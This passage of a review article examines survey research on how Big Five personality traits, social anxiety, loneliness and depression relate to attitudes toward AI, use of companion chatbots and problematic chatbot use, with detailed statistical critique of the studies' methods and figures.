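So about 60 in 100 of the more agreeable people would be above the median in attitude, compared with 40 in 100 of the less agreeable. If both scores follow a bell curve, these figures slightly overstate the difference, and the exact share is 0.50 + arcsin(0.20) / π ≈ 0.56, a split of 56 to 44. Either way, guessing a stranger's attitude to AI from their agreeableness would be only a little more accurate than tossing a coin.

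Most links between personality and AI are this size or smaller. *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI* (2025) covered 316 people in the UK and 323 in an Arab sample, and found that personality mattered less than the researchers had expected. Conscientiousness had more influence in the Arab sample, while openness had more influence in the UK sample.

### Agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness

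Agreeableness predicts attitudes better than it predicts behaviour. In *Personality traits predict students’ use of generative AI in higher education*, Dolan (2025) reports on a survey in which Ibrahim Arpaci and colleagues questioned 1,016 Turkish students who had all used generative AI for their studies. Agreeable students did not use it significantly more than others. In a review of 12 studies of personality and tools based on language models, Wittig and colleagues list one in which agreeable people used ChatGPT less.

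Intention falls between attitude and use. Liu and Chen (2025), in *Chatbot-aided product purchases among Generation Z*, surveyed 480 Chinese people aged 16 to 29 who had used chatbots that recommend products. More agreeable respondents were more inclined to buy what the chatbot recommended (standardised coefficient 0.18). An agreeable person can think kindly of AI or answer politely about a future purchase without effort, whereas regular use takes time and needs a reason.

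Openness predicts acceptance more consistently. It was the strongest predictor of use among the Turkish students and predicted intention to buy among the Chinese shoppers (0.15). *Who is most likely to accept AI chatbots* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 233 university students in China and found that more open students considered ChatGPT more useful for learning languages. The study used the technology acceptance model, in which people take up a tool if they find it useful and easy to use. Students who found ChatGPT easy to use also tended to find it useful, and those who found it useful had a better attitude to it and a stronger intention to use it.

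Conscientious students in the same study rated ChatGPT as more useful and easier to use. The researchers interviewed 15 of the students and traced these ratings to goal-directed routines. But conscientious people used generative AI less in two studies included in the review by Wittig and colleagues, and more in the Turkish survey. The wording of the questions may explain part of this difference. The Turkish students rated statements such as "I often use generative AI to learn new concepts", which describes diligent study, and a diligent student may well agree with that but still refuse to let a chatbot write an essay.

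### Neuroticism and dependence

Neurotic people tend to be slightly less accepting of AI. In Japan, they had less positive attitudes toward it (−0.17) and more negative ones (0.14). More neurotic students found ChatGPT harder to use in Du and colleagues' study, and more neurotic Turkish students used generative AI less. In *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education*, more neurotic medical students in China were more concerned about data privacy and security.

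Liu and Chen's results appear to contradict this, because neuroticism had a coefficient of only 0.02 for intention to buy, but the simple correlation between the two was −0.39. The coefficient is smaller because the statistical model also held constant how expert, interactive, trustworthy and customised shoppers thought the chatbot was. If neurotic shoppers are reluctant to buy because they doubt the chatbot's expertise, holding perceived expertise constant removes that reluctance from the result. The correlations also need some caution. Shoppers who found the chatbot more trustworthy apparently found it less expert (−0.53) and were less inclined to buy (−0.37). This is so implausible that the researchers may have scored the trustworthiness scale backwards.

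Dependence might be expected to follow a different pattern, with anxious people leaning on chatbots most. Zhang, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Personality profiles and usage experience are associated with trust and dependence*, found the reverse. In October 2025 they surveyed 502 users of text-based generative AI, most of them in China and the rest in South Korea. They sorted people into three groups with similar Big Five profiles, instead of taking one trait at a time:

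- The "emotionally sensitive" were high in neuroticism and low in the other four traits.
- The "well-adjusted" were low in neuroticism and high in the other four.
- The "outgoing-unstructured" were fairly extraverted and agreeable, with middling conscientiousness and lower openness and neuroticism.

Dependence and trust both run from 1 to 7 in the table. The paper does not state the last column, but the group averages imply it.

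| Profile | People | Dependence | Trust | Use AI more than 10 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally sensitive | 65 | 3.26 | 2.96 | 18% |
| Well-adjusted | 371 | 4.90 | 4.63 | 68% |
| Outgoing-unstructured | 66 | 3.45 | 4.98 | 36% |

The well-adjusted group was the most dependent on AI and had by far the largest share of heavy users. Dependence here means relying on AI to carry out tasks, which a busy, contented office worker may do all day. It differs from problematic use, in which people struggle to control how much they use a chatbot. The outgoing group trusted AI most but relied on it much less than the well-adjusted group did, so greater trust doesn't always come with greater dependence.

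Some of the pattern may reflect how people fill in questionnaires. The emotionally sensitive group scored lowest on trust and dependence, but also on confidence in using AI and on critical thinking about it. One would expect people who distrust AI to check its answers more carefully, so this group may have chosen low numbers throughout. The group also included only about 12 heavy users, too few to show much about what happens when such people use AI a lot.

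### Do introverts or extraverts take to AI more?

Findings on extraversion seem to conflict. In *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, Schepman and Rodway (2023) found that introverts had more positive attitudes to AI. They attributed this to algorithm appreciation, the tendency to value an algorithm's judgement above a person's. But in a survey, Tingjun Deng, Dake Wang and colleagues found that extraverts used ChatGPT more.

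*Highly conscientious people might hesitate to use generative AI models* (Petrova, 2026) describes the second survey. In March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, Deng and colleagues surveyed 784 people in China who had tried it at least once. Most were students and young professionals in eastern coastal cities. The survey measured extraversion, openness and conscientiousness, but not agreeableness or neuroticism. Only extraversion was directly associated with how often people used ChatGPT.

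"Direct" has a technical meaning here. The researchers estimated several links at once, including a chain in which a trait goes with the belief that using ChatGPT improves one's image, that belief goes with confidence in using it, and confidence goes with use. A direct association is whatever remains after the model has accounted for such chains. Openness and conscientiousness had no direct association with use but were connected to it through the chain. The contribution of a chain is the product of its links, so it is usually modest. With invented coefficients of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, it would be

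0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08

More extraverted people also believed more strongly in the social benefits of using ChatGPT. The direct association with extraversion might reflect a liking for conversation, as Petrova suggests, or something else the survey did not measure, such as having more friends who talked about the new program.

#### Different outcomes

Perhaps introverts think better of AI while extraverts use chatbots more. A plausible reason is that much of AI sorts, predicts and decides without any conversation, which may suit introverts, while chatbots offer conversation. Liu and Chen's results are consistent with the idea that extraverts use chatbots more, since extraversion was the strongest of the five traits in predicting intention to buy (0.22). The effect was larger among people who like trying new technology, with a coefficient of 0.36 for those high in this kind of innovativeness,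 0.23 for those in the middle, and a non-significant 0.12 for those who were low.

The rest of the evidence is more mixed. Przyborowska's *Big Five personality traits, attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 429 university students of foreign languages and found that extraverts had more positive attitudes to AI. But the review by Wittig and colleagues lists three studies that found no significant link between extraversion and use of ChatGPT or similar tools, and another in which extraverts considered advice from a language model less useful than introverts did.

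In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool*, Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026) studied the same people's attitudes to AI in general and to ChatGPT. They expected introverts to view both more favourably, since ChatGPT can stand in for a tiring conversation, but did not find this among 472 Serbian adults. More extraverted men were more likely to see ChatGPT as a learning tool (standardised coefficient 0.14), and more extraverted women were less likely to see it as a danger to humanity (−0.17). Neither link reappeared in a second study of 117 Serbians and 112 Germans, though its main analyses combined men and women.

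Weak measurement could have hidden other links. Jovančević and colleagues measured six traits with only 24 items, and the reliability of the scales ranged from 0.29 to 0.59, where 1 would mean no random error. Random error shrinks a correlation by the square root of the reliability. If a trait truly correlates at 0.20 with a perfectly measured attitude, a scale with a reliability of 0.50 will on average show

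0.20 × √0.50 ≈ 0.14

#### Different samples

Deng and colleagues and the Turkish survey both left out people who had never used ChatGPT. The Turkish survey found a small positive link between extraversion and use, but such samples can only show who uses a chatbot more often after trying it, not who avoids it. Liu and Chen's shoppers were 22 on average and nearly three quarters were men, whereas the Japanese respondents were 52 on average. Extraversion might matter more among the young, who may pick up new programs from one another. But the two studies of Chinese medical students found no significant link between extraversion and attitudes, so youth and country cannot fully explain the differing results.

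Chance explains a good deal of the variation in attitudes. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a small correlation is roughly the correlation plus or minus 2 / √*n*, where *n* is the number of people:

| Sample | Correlation of extraversion with positive attitude | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| United States (298) | 0.04 | −0.07 to 0.15 |
| Japan (3,689) | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| China (253) | −0.03 | −0.15 to 0.09 |

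A true correlation of 0.07 would be compatible with all three results. It would account for only half a per cent of the variation in attitudes, so the relationship may be too weak to need much explanation.

Sampling error is less likely to explain the largest correlations in the review. Wittig and colleagues cite a study by Glaveanu and Maier that found correlations of 0.56 to 0.71 between extraversion and attitudes to ChatGPT. If these held generally, extraversion would explain 31 to 50 per cent of the variance in attitudes, and other studies would be unlikely to find correlations near zero. The high figures seem more likely to come from something particular to that sample or its questionnaires.

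#### Different dates

Schepman and Rodway submitted their paper in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Their respondents would have associated AI more with algorithms that work in the background than with chatbots. The Japanese and Serbian surveys used versions of the same attitude scale after ChatGPT had become familiar, and neither replicated the finding that introverts viewed AI more positively. In Japan, extraverts were very slightly more positive. These results are consistent with a change in what people understood by "AI", but the surveys also differed in country, language and personality questionnaire, so the effect of date cannot be isolated.

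Timing may also partly explain why extraverts used ChatGPT more. In March 2023 it was a novelty that people showed to their friends, and extraverts would have had more occasions to do so. By autumn 2024, extraversion still predicted use among the Turkish students, but less strongly than openness or conscientiousness.

When the studies were done and what they measured together explain the conflicting findings on introverts and extraverts better than either does alone. The finding that introverts are more accepting rests mainly on a survey about AI in general from before ChatGPT, while the finding that extraverts are more accepting comes mostly from young people's reports of how they use chatbots or plan to use them. Neither finding is reliable enough to predict what a particular introvert or extravert will do.

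### Why neuroticism and introversion can't replace a social anxiety score

None of these Big Five surveys compared a chatbot with a human partner or set out to measure fear of being judged, and that fear is hard to infer from a neuroticism score. Liu and Chen's neuroticism scale, for example, consisted of four reverse-scored statements about worrying little, never becoming tense, being hard to unnerve and keeping calm under pressure. A person who worries constantly about money and health but enjoys parties would score high, while someone who is calm except when speaking to strangers might well score low.

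Extraversion scales have the opposite problem, because they mix how much people socialise with how comfortable they feel doing it. The version printed in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes "Don't talk a lot" and "Have little to say", but also "Feel comfortable around people". A longer list in *Mind Reading or Misreading* (2025) adds "Often feel uncomfortable around others" and "Find it difficult to approach others". A contented introvert and an anxious one can therefore get the same low score from different answers. They probably want different things from a chatbot, since the anxious introvert may long for conversation that the contented one is happy to do without.

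Combining extraversion and neuroticism does not solve this problem. In the study by Stein and colleagues, the two correlated at −0.44, so they shared about 19 per cent of their variance. Many people are high in one without being low in the other. Even among Costache and colleagues' Swedish patients with social anxiety disorder, only a third had the textbook combination of high neuroticism and low extraversion.

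The substitution can also get the direction wrong. Neurotic people are, if anything, slightly less accepting of AI, but the more socially anxious Chinese students surveyed by Li and colleagues trusted chatbots slightly more (0.22). Both can be true, even if social anxiety and neuroticism are closely related. Suppose that they correlate at 0.7, which is generous, and that neuroticism correlates with a positive attitude to AI at −0.17, as in Japan. Mathematically, the correlation between social anxiety and attitude must then lie within

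0.7 × (−0.17) ± √[(1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.17²)]

which runs from −0.82 to 0.58. The extremes are unrealistic, but a modest positive correlation like the one Li and colleagues found for trust falls comfortably inside the range. A survey that measures neuroticism alone therefore leaves open whether socially anxious people like AI more than others do or less.

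## Who intends to use a companion chatbot

Big Five traits do little to predict who accepts chatbots in general, but people who turn to them for company are a smaller group and may have more in common. In February 2026, 4 per cent of US adults used chatbots for companionship and 10 per cent for emotional support or advice, compared with 42 per cent who used them to search for information, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Emotional support was a more common use among adults under 30, at one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

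Latikka, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *Individual and well-being factors associated with social chatbot usage*, surveyed adults in six European countries in autumn 2023 about using chatbots as a form of friendship. The share who did so ranged from 9 per cent in Ireland to 18 per cent in Italy. These figures are well above the American 4 per cent even though the European survey is older, so the wording of the question probably matters a good deal. Users were younger than non-users in every country and reported more psychological distress. They were also lonelier in France, Germany, Italy and Poland, but there was no detectable difference in loneliness in Finland or Ireland.

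### Experience, attitude and intention

Rüth, Eifler and Schneider (2026), in *Why should I use social chatbots?*, examined which personal characteristics are associated with intending to use a companion chatbot. Their 180 participants (129 women) had an average age of 29, and most were psychology students. Everyone read an invented chat in which a chatbot discussed its plans to go out for dinner with a friend. They rated how human the chatbot seemed and how strongly they intended to use such chatbots, then answered questions about themselves. On average, participants had little intention of using them.

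The table shows seven of the 14 characteristics. The coefficients come from a regression that included all 14 at once.

| Characteristic | Correlation with intention | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with companion chatbots | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Favourable attitude to them | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Perceived usefulness | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Belief that important people approve | 0.52 | 0.05 |
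| Social support | −0.51 | −0.10 |
| Attachment anxiety | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Perceived human-likeness | 0.07 | −0.01 |

The correlations for attachment anxiety and perceived human-likeness were not statistically significant. In the regression, only experience and attitude were.

Together the 14 characteristics explained 75 per cent of the variation in intention, which is remarkably high for a psychological survey. But experience alone shares 0.84² ≈ 0.71, or 71 per cent, of its variation with intention, so the other 13 add only about four percentage points. And the experience scale hardly measures a separate characteristic. One of its items is "I would describe myself as a user of social chatbots", while an item for intention is "I plan to use social chatbots for conversations in the near future". People who use something usually plan to go on using it. Corrected for random error in both scales,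 whose reliabilities are 0.96 and 0.94, the correlation is higher still:

0.84 / √(0.96 × 0.94) ≈ 0.88

At 0.88, the two scales measure nearly the same thing. The model therefore mostly predicts whether current users will continue, and explains little about why people start using a companion chatbot.

The attitude and usefulness scales have a milder form of the same problem. Agreeing that "having conversations with social chatbots is good" partly implies being willing to have one. In *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research*, Gefen and Larsen (2017) took questionnaire items from the technology acceptance model, which Rüth and colleagues also drew on, and measured how closely the items' key words were associated in newspaper and magazine articles. These associations alone, without any survey answers, sorted the items into roughly the right scales and reproduced some of the expected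 links between them. Real survey answers still fitted the model significantly better, so wording is only part of the explanation.

Recruitment may have raised the correlations further. Rüth and colleagues advertised on Facebook, Reddit and WhatsApp, focusing on groups about companion chatbots and groups about research studies. A sample drawn from two such sources can produce a high correlation even if none exists within either. Suppose that 150 students average 1.5 on both experience and intention, that 30 chatbot enthusiasts average 5.5 on both, and that within each group the two scores are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 1. The variance between the groups is (1/6) × (5/6) × 4² ≈ 2.22, and the correlation in the combined sample is

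2.22 / (2.22 + 1) ≈ 0.69

The −0.51 for social support could have arisen partly this way, if members of the chatbot groups had less support than the psychology students. But the regression coefficient of −0.10 could be too small, because holding experience constant hides any influence of support on who starts using companion chatbots. The true importance of support probably lies between the two figures.

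The non-significant results are not strong evidence that there is no relationship either. With 178 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the attachment anxiety correlation runs from about −0.01 to 0.29. Xu and colleagues found that attachment anxiety changed how customers responded to a warm style, which could be true even if attachment anxiety had little to do with intention overall.

### Names, avatars and what the chatbot talks about

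Rüth and colleagues then tested human-like design directly. The same 180 people read chats with five chatbots, which appeared either with a popular woman's name, such as Flora, and a cartoon portrait, or with a label such as ChatBotA and a schematic picture. Intention was slightly higher for the human-like versions (p = 0.006). The partial eta squared was 0.04, meaning that design accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation left after allowing for other differences between people and chatbots. In terms of each person's own difference between the two versions, the average was

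√(7.85 / 180) ≈ 0.21

standard deviations, where 7.85 is the test statistic. This is a small effect.

It is also unclear whether human-likeness caused the effect of design. Participants rated the versions with names and portraits at 3.62 for human-likeness and the versions without them at 3.56, which was not a significant difference. They may have found the portraits more attractive, or guessed the purpose of the study after seeing both kinds. The effect of design was no longer significant when the researchers added age and gender to the analysis (p = 0.072). That could be due to the method, because this type of analysis can test the effect for an imaginary participant aged zero unless researchers first subtract the average age from each participant's age.

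The chatbot's topic of conversation made more difference than its name and face. Differences among the five chatbots had a partial eta squared of 0.08, and the one giving advice about a house plant received higher intention ratings than all the others. For people with little experience of companion chatbots, practical help may be a better reason to start using one than a human-looking companion.

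### Social anxiety among people who already use companions

*Exploring the psychological factors influencing intention to use AI virtual companions* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 712 people in China who had all used companion apps such as Xingye and Maoxiang. Unlike the study by Rüth and colleagues, it measured social anxiety, using three statements about being a shy person, avoiding conversation with strangers and feeling nervous with unfamiliar people. It measured intention as willingness to continue using such apps, to use them more often and to recommend them to friends or family.

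People with more social anxiety tended to report a stronger intention to use a companion chatbot. The simple correlation was 0.31, larger than most of the correlations between Big Five traits and attitudes to AI. However, social anxiety was not significantly related to intention in a model with five other predictors (path coefficient 0.069, p = 0.062). Sun and colleagues conclude that it may not directly drive people to use companion apps.

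The published figures show where the difference comes from. In a linear model like this one, the simple correlation between social anxiety and intention equals the direct path between them plus, for each other predictor, its correlation with social anxiety multiplied by its own path to intention.

| Predictor | Correlation with social anxiety | Path to intention | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | 0.334 | 0.260 | 0.087 |
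| Perceived usefulness | 0.440 | 0.141 | 0.062 |
| Enjoyment | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.057 |
| Perceived human-likeness | 0.113 | 0.178 | 0.020 |
| Ease of use | 0.431 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Social anxiety itself | | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Total | | | 0.309 |

(The paper's own correlation table gives 0.145 for social anxiety and trust, but it seems to have swapped this with the 0.334 for human-likeness and trust. The correlations of individual questions fit the corrected order, and only with it do the products add up to 0.309.)

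Users who were more anxious trusted the apps more, found them more useful and enjoyed them more, and these three judgements account for two thirds of the correlation between anxiety and intention to use the apps. Human-likeness contributes very little, because more anxious users saw the apps as only slightly more human-like than less anxious users did. They might still value human-likeness more when they see it, but Sun and colleagues tested only age and gender as moderators. Perceived human-likeness was more strongly related to intention among people aged 36 to 55 (0.288) than among younger adults (0.096).

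Shyness correlates at 0.43 with finding an app easy to operate, which is odd. One possible explanation is that agreeing with any statement in the questionnaire raised the score, so people who tend to agree with statements would score high on everything. This tendency could also have raised the 0.31 somewhat, but it probably did not produce all of it, because perceived human-likeness would then correlate well with the other scales too, and its correlation with most of them is only about 0.10.

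Sun and colleagues also trained ten small neural networks to predict intention from the four significant predictors, and report that human-likeness was almost as important as trust. This result appears to come from misplaced digits in two values. The four importance values in each network should add up to 1, and they do in eight of the ten. In the other two they add up to about 1.8 and 1.7, because human-likeness has values of 0.902 and 0.807. If these should be 0.092 and 0.087, the values in every network add up to 1, and the average importance of human-likeness falls from 0.317 to 0.164. Human-likeness would then be the least important of the four predictors, with half the importance of trust (0.328).

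Everyone surveyed already used a companion chatbot, so the results concern who wants to continue rather than who starts. The scale may also understate anxious users' intention to continue, because it includes recommending the app to family, which requires admitting that they use it.

### Using chatbots often and finding them easier than people

For *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, Greenwood and Shang (2026) surveyed 361 American chatbot users in December 2025, about half aged 18 to 24 and half aged 48 to 54. Participants reported separately how often they used chatbots of any kind, how much comfort chatbots gave them, and whether they found chatbots easier to deal with than people. One statement about ease was "I feel like I can be more open when communicating with chatbots".

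The younger group was lonelier, had more attachment anxiety, used chatbots more often and found them more comforting. With age group held constant, however, neither loneliness nor attachment anxiety was significantly related to how often people used chatbots or how comforting they found them. Both were correlated with finding chatbots easier than people, but loneliness (0.11) accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation and attachment anxiety (0.15) for about 2 per cent.

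The result for frequency is not surprising, because many people use chatbots for searching and work. Someone who asks ChatGPT for spreadsheet formulas all day is a frequent user but may have plenty of friends, so frequency of general use is a poor measure of interest in companionship.

A comfort score concerns the chatbot alone, while an ease score compares it with people. A person can score high on ease because they find chatbots pleasant or because they find people difficult, and the second seems at least as likely for someone who worries that others do not really love them. On this reading, vulnerable people find chatbots easier because they find people harder to deal with, not because they find chatbots especially comforting. This does not establish that they would choose a chatbot over a friend, and neither does the relief of anxious students who expected to meet a robot in Nomura and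 colleagues' experiment.

Among the younger adults, attachment anxiety was significantly linked to ease but not to comfort, which is weaker evidence of a real difference than it may seem. Each extra point of attachment anxiety went with 0.33 points more ease (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.60) and 0.17 points more comfort (−0.08 to 0.41), both on seven-point scales. The intervals overlap widely, and Greenwood and Shang did not test the difference. It is also uncertain whether loneliness matters more for the young. Its link with ease was significant only in the younger group, but the difference between the age groups was not significant (p = 0.081).

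A larger survey, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), supports the distinction between amount and kind of use. It covered 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. The size of users' social networks was not detectably related to how intensively they used the service (0.01). But people with smaller networks were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose and more willing to disclose personal matters to the chatbot (−0.10).

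Even users' stated reasons for using chatbots are an imperfect guide to who uses them for companionship. Only 12 per cent of these users named companionship as their main reason, yet 51 per cent used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot. Some of this was role-play in a story, and some users may have come for entertainment and found company as well. A survey of intentions would miss people who never planned to use a chatbot as a companion.

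### Depression, loneliness and use for company

In *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students*, Lai, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked 1,379 students at Chinese universities how often they used chatbots for learning and, separately, for companionship. Students who were more depressed used chatbots more for companionship (correlation 0.17), but depression had almost no relation to use for learning (0.02). The researchers might have missed this difference if they had asked only about chatbot use in general.

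Loneliness statistically mediated about half of the link between depression and companionship use. Depression was strongly related to loneliness (0.668), and loneliness to companionship use with depression held constant (0.134):

through loneliness: 0.668 × 0.134 ≈ 0.09

remaining direct link: 0.09

total: 0.18

The same data fit other orders of events. Loneliness could make students depressed, in which case depression would account for roughly 30 per cent of the link between loneliness and companionship use. Spending evenings with a chatbot could also make students lonelier. A single survey cannot distinguish these possibilities. The mediation appeared only among men.

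The correlation between loneliness and companionship use was 0.19. Both this and the 0.11 that Greenwood and Shang found for ease are far weaker than the −0.51 between social support and intention in Rüth and colleagues' German sample. Support and loneliness are not exact opposites, but the gap is more reason to suspect that recruiting in chatbot groups inflated the German correlation.

Companionship use was more closely related to mind perception (0.39) than to depression or loneliness. Mind perception here means how far students thought chatbots could, for example, think, remember, and feel pleasure or pain. Students who saw more of a mind in chatbots also used them more for learning (0.26), so part of the relationship may reflect enthusiasm for chatbots in general. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that regular use could also lead people to perceive a mind.

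As the three-condition theory predicts, lonelier students were more inclined to see a mind in chatbots, but only slightly (0.10). Loneliness was more strongly related to using chatbots for companionship among students who saw little mind in them, while depression was more strongly related to it among those who saw a lot. Lai and colleagues suggest that a lonely student may want only someone to chat to, which a plain program can provide, while a depressed student wants to feel understood.

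## Social anxiety and problematic chatbot use

Companion chatbot use is problematic when people find it hard to control and it interferes with their lives. People can use a chatbot every day without trouble. Researchers measure problematic use by questionnaire, and a high score is not a diagnosis. Socially anxious people tend to score higher, and researchers have proposed several causal chains to explain why.

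### Loneliness, rumination and mind perception

Hu, Mao and Kim (2023), in *How social anxiety leads to problematic use of conversational AI*, surveyed 516 users with an average age of 27. More socially anxious users had higher problematic-use scores. Loneliness and then rumination statistically mediated this link. Rumination is the habit of going over one's bad feelings, and their causes and consequences, again and again. In everyday terms, the chain might work like this:

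1. Fear of being judged keeps someone away from other people.
2. The person becomes lonely.
3. Alone in the evening, they keep going over what they said at work and why nobody has called.
4. A chatbot takes their mind off it, and they turn to it so often that they find it hard to stop.

The abstract gives no coefficients, so it doesn't show how much of the link between social anxiety and problematic use runs through this chain.

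Mind perception changed two of the links in opposite directions. Among users who saw more of a mind in the chatbot, social anxiety was more strongly related to problematic use, but rumination was less strongly related to it. An equation with invented coefficients shows how both can happen at once. Let *A*, *R* and *M* be a user's social anxiety, rumination and mind perception, in standard deviations from the average:

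problematic use = 0.2*A* + 0.3*R* + 0.1*AM* − 0.1*RM*

For users one standard deviation above the average in mind perception, the coefficient is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 for social anxiety and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for rumination. For users one standard deviation below the average, the coefficients are 0.1 for social anxiety and 0.4 for rumination.

Perhaps anxious users want company, and a chatbot that seems to have a mind offers more of it. Ruminating users may want reassurance, which might settle a worry better when it seems to come from someone who understands. Ruminating users who see only a program might have to keep coming back for more reassurance. This is speculation, and it fits poorly with the survey by Lai and colleagues, in which depression was more strongly related to companionship use among students who saw a lot of mind in chatbots, although companionship use isn't necessarily problematic.

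### What a problematic-use score measures

Hu, Mao and Kim measured problematic use with six items adapted from a Facebook addiction scale. Other researchers had already replaced "Facebook" with "social media", which Hu, Mao and Kim replaced with "CAI", for conversational AI. The items include "I spend a lot of time thinking about CAI" and "I tried to reduce my use of CAI but was unsuccessful". People rate each item from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often), so totals range from 6 to 30.

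The scale is based on a theory that behavioural addictions have six components. The two items above correspond to salience (the activity takes over someone's thoughts) and relapse. The other components are tolerance (needing more and more of it), withdrawal (feeling bad without it), mood modification (using it to feel better) and conflict with other parts of life.

A total near the middle of the scale is hard to interpret. Someone who chooses the middle answer every time scores 18, and the average in one survey of Chinese undergraduates was 18.2. The typical student in that survey seems unlikely to have had a serious problem.

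Heng and Zhang (2025), in *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, gave the same six questions to 504 Chinese users, who averaged only 2.1 per question. Attachment anxiety correlated with problematic use at 0.48. As with social anxiety and mind perception, the link was stronger among people who tended to see AI as human, for example by agreeing that "AI is alive". An extra point of attachment anxiety went with 0.26 points more problematic use per question for someone with an average tendency of this kind. For people one standard deviation (1.015 points) below or above the average, the published coefficients imply

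below: 0.260 − 0.158 × 1.015 ≈ 0.10

above: 0.260 + 0.158 × 1.015 ≈ 0.42

Emotional attachment to the chatbot statistically mediated much of the relationship. Heng and Zhang report that it accounted for 38.7 per cent, but their coefficients imply about two thirds for the average user (0.445 × 0.384 ≈ 0.17, out of a total of 0.26).

Emotional attachment and problematic use may not have been distinct in this survey. They correlated at 0.80, or about 0.86 after correction for random error in both scales, so people ranked in nearly the same order on the two questionnaires. The result may therefore mostly show that attachment anxiety goes with one broad kind of involvement with chatbots. Heng and Zhang also did not measure social anxiety.

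### Different orders for the same variables

In *Loneliness and problematic use of conversational artificial intelligence among college students*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 undergraduates at a university in western China, 70 per cent of them men. In their model, loneliness leads to social anxiety, the effort of coping with that anxiety weakens students' self-control, and they then find it harder to limit their use of chatbots.

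| Student characteristic | Correlation with problematic use | Coefficient with the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Social anxiety | 0.28 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Self-control | −0.35 | −0.23 |

Among students who were equally lonely and had equal self-control, then, social anxiety had little detectable relation to problematic use. Li, Shi and colleagues nevertheless report a significant indirect effect of loneliness through social anxiety alone, estimated at 0.025 with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.010 to 0.061. The lower limit has probably lost a minus sign. Their standard error of 0.018 implies an interval of roughly

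0.025 ± 1.96 × 0.018, or −0.010 to 0.060

which includes zero. The path through both social anxiety and self-control has better support but is also small. It comes to 0.327 × (−0.356) × (−0.228) ≈ 0.027, or 6 per cent of the total association between loneliness and problematic use.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started the chain with self-efficacy, people's belief that they can achieve what they set out to do. In *How self-efficacy influences Chinese university students' GenAI dependency*, they surveyed 758 students. They expected students with low self-efficacy to be more socially anxious, to ruminate more and so to depend more on generative AI. They found this indirect pattern, but overall, students with higher self-efficacy depended on AI more. One of their explanations is that students take credit for what AI does for them, which would mean that AI use raises self-efficacy, the reverse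 of the order in their model.

In *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, Shen, Liu and Yan (2026) surveyed 395 adult chatbot users recruited online in China. They modelled chatbot dependence as a possible result of social anxiety and a possible influence on resilience, the capacity to cope with setbacks and recover from them. They defined dependence as relying on chatbots for information, emotional support and everyday decisions, which need not be problematic.

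More socially anxious people were much more dependent on chatbots (correlation 0.62) and much less resilient (−0.72). Dependence added little to the picture. With social anxiety held constant, its standardised coefficient for resilience was only −0.13, so the path through dependence was

0.623 × (−0.126) ≈ −0.08

or about 11 per cent of the association between social anxiety and resilience. Support from family and friends weakened the link between social anxiety and dependence, but this accounted for only 0.7 per cent of the variation in dependence.

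The correlation of 0.62 is more than twice the 0.28 that Li, Shi and colleagues found for problematic use. Part of the difference could come from a general tendency to agree with statements, which may also have affected the survey by Sun and colleagues. A single factor accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in answers in the survey by Shen and colleagues, compared with 13 per cent in the survey by Li, Shi and colleagues. Shen and colleagues also note that less resilient people may rely on AI more, in which case resilience would be the first step in their proposed chain instead of the last.

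### Why one survey can't settle the order

A significant indirect effect in a mediation model is not evidence that the variables occur in the proposed order. The published correlations from Li, Shi and colleagues illustrate why. Leaving self-control aside, loneliness correlated with social anxiety at 0.328 and with problematic use at 0.411, and social anxiety correlated with problematic use at 0.276. These three correlations are enough to calculate a full model, in which every variable has a path to all the variables after it, for any order.

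| Assumed order | First to second | Second to third | First to third, directly | Share of first-to-third link that is indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness → social anxiety → problematic use | 0.328 | 0.158 | 0.359 | 13% |
| Social anxiety → loneliness → problematic use | 0.328 | 0.359 | 0.158 | 43% |
| Problematic use → loneliness → social anxiety | 0.411 | 0.258 | 0.170 | 38% |

All three models reproduce the correlations exactly. In the last one, for example, the correlation between problematic use and social anxiety is the direct path plus the indirect one:

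0.170 + 0.411 × 0.258 ≈ 0.276

This always works because three correlations provide exactly enough information to calculate three paths, with none left over to test whether the model is wrong. Four variables have six correlations, six paths and 24 possible orders, and again every order fits perfectly. A researcher who tests only one order will often find a significant indirect effect, but could have found one for several others too.

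Data can sometimes rule out models that omit some of the paths, because those models can fail to fit. Knowledge from outside the survey also helps. Social anxiety often begins in adolescence, and many adults had it before they ever used a chatbot, so chatbots are unlikely to have caused the original fear, but heavy use could still make it worse or keep it from fading. A common cause such as depression could also produce some of the correlations, even if none of the three variables affects another.

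### Following students for a semester

To find out what comes first, researchers can question the same people repeatedly. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Jiangnan Hu, 2026; not the Hu who worked with Mao and Kim) surveyed 1,200 chatbot users at four Chinese colleges three times in one semester, about eight weeks apart. The students reported how supported they felt by AI chat tools, how anxious they felt in social interaction and how lonely they were, but they were not asked about problematic use.

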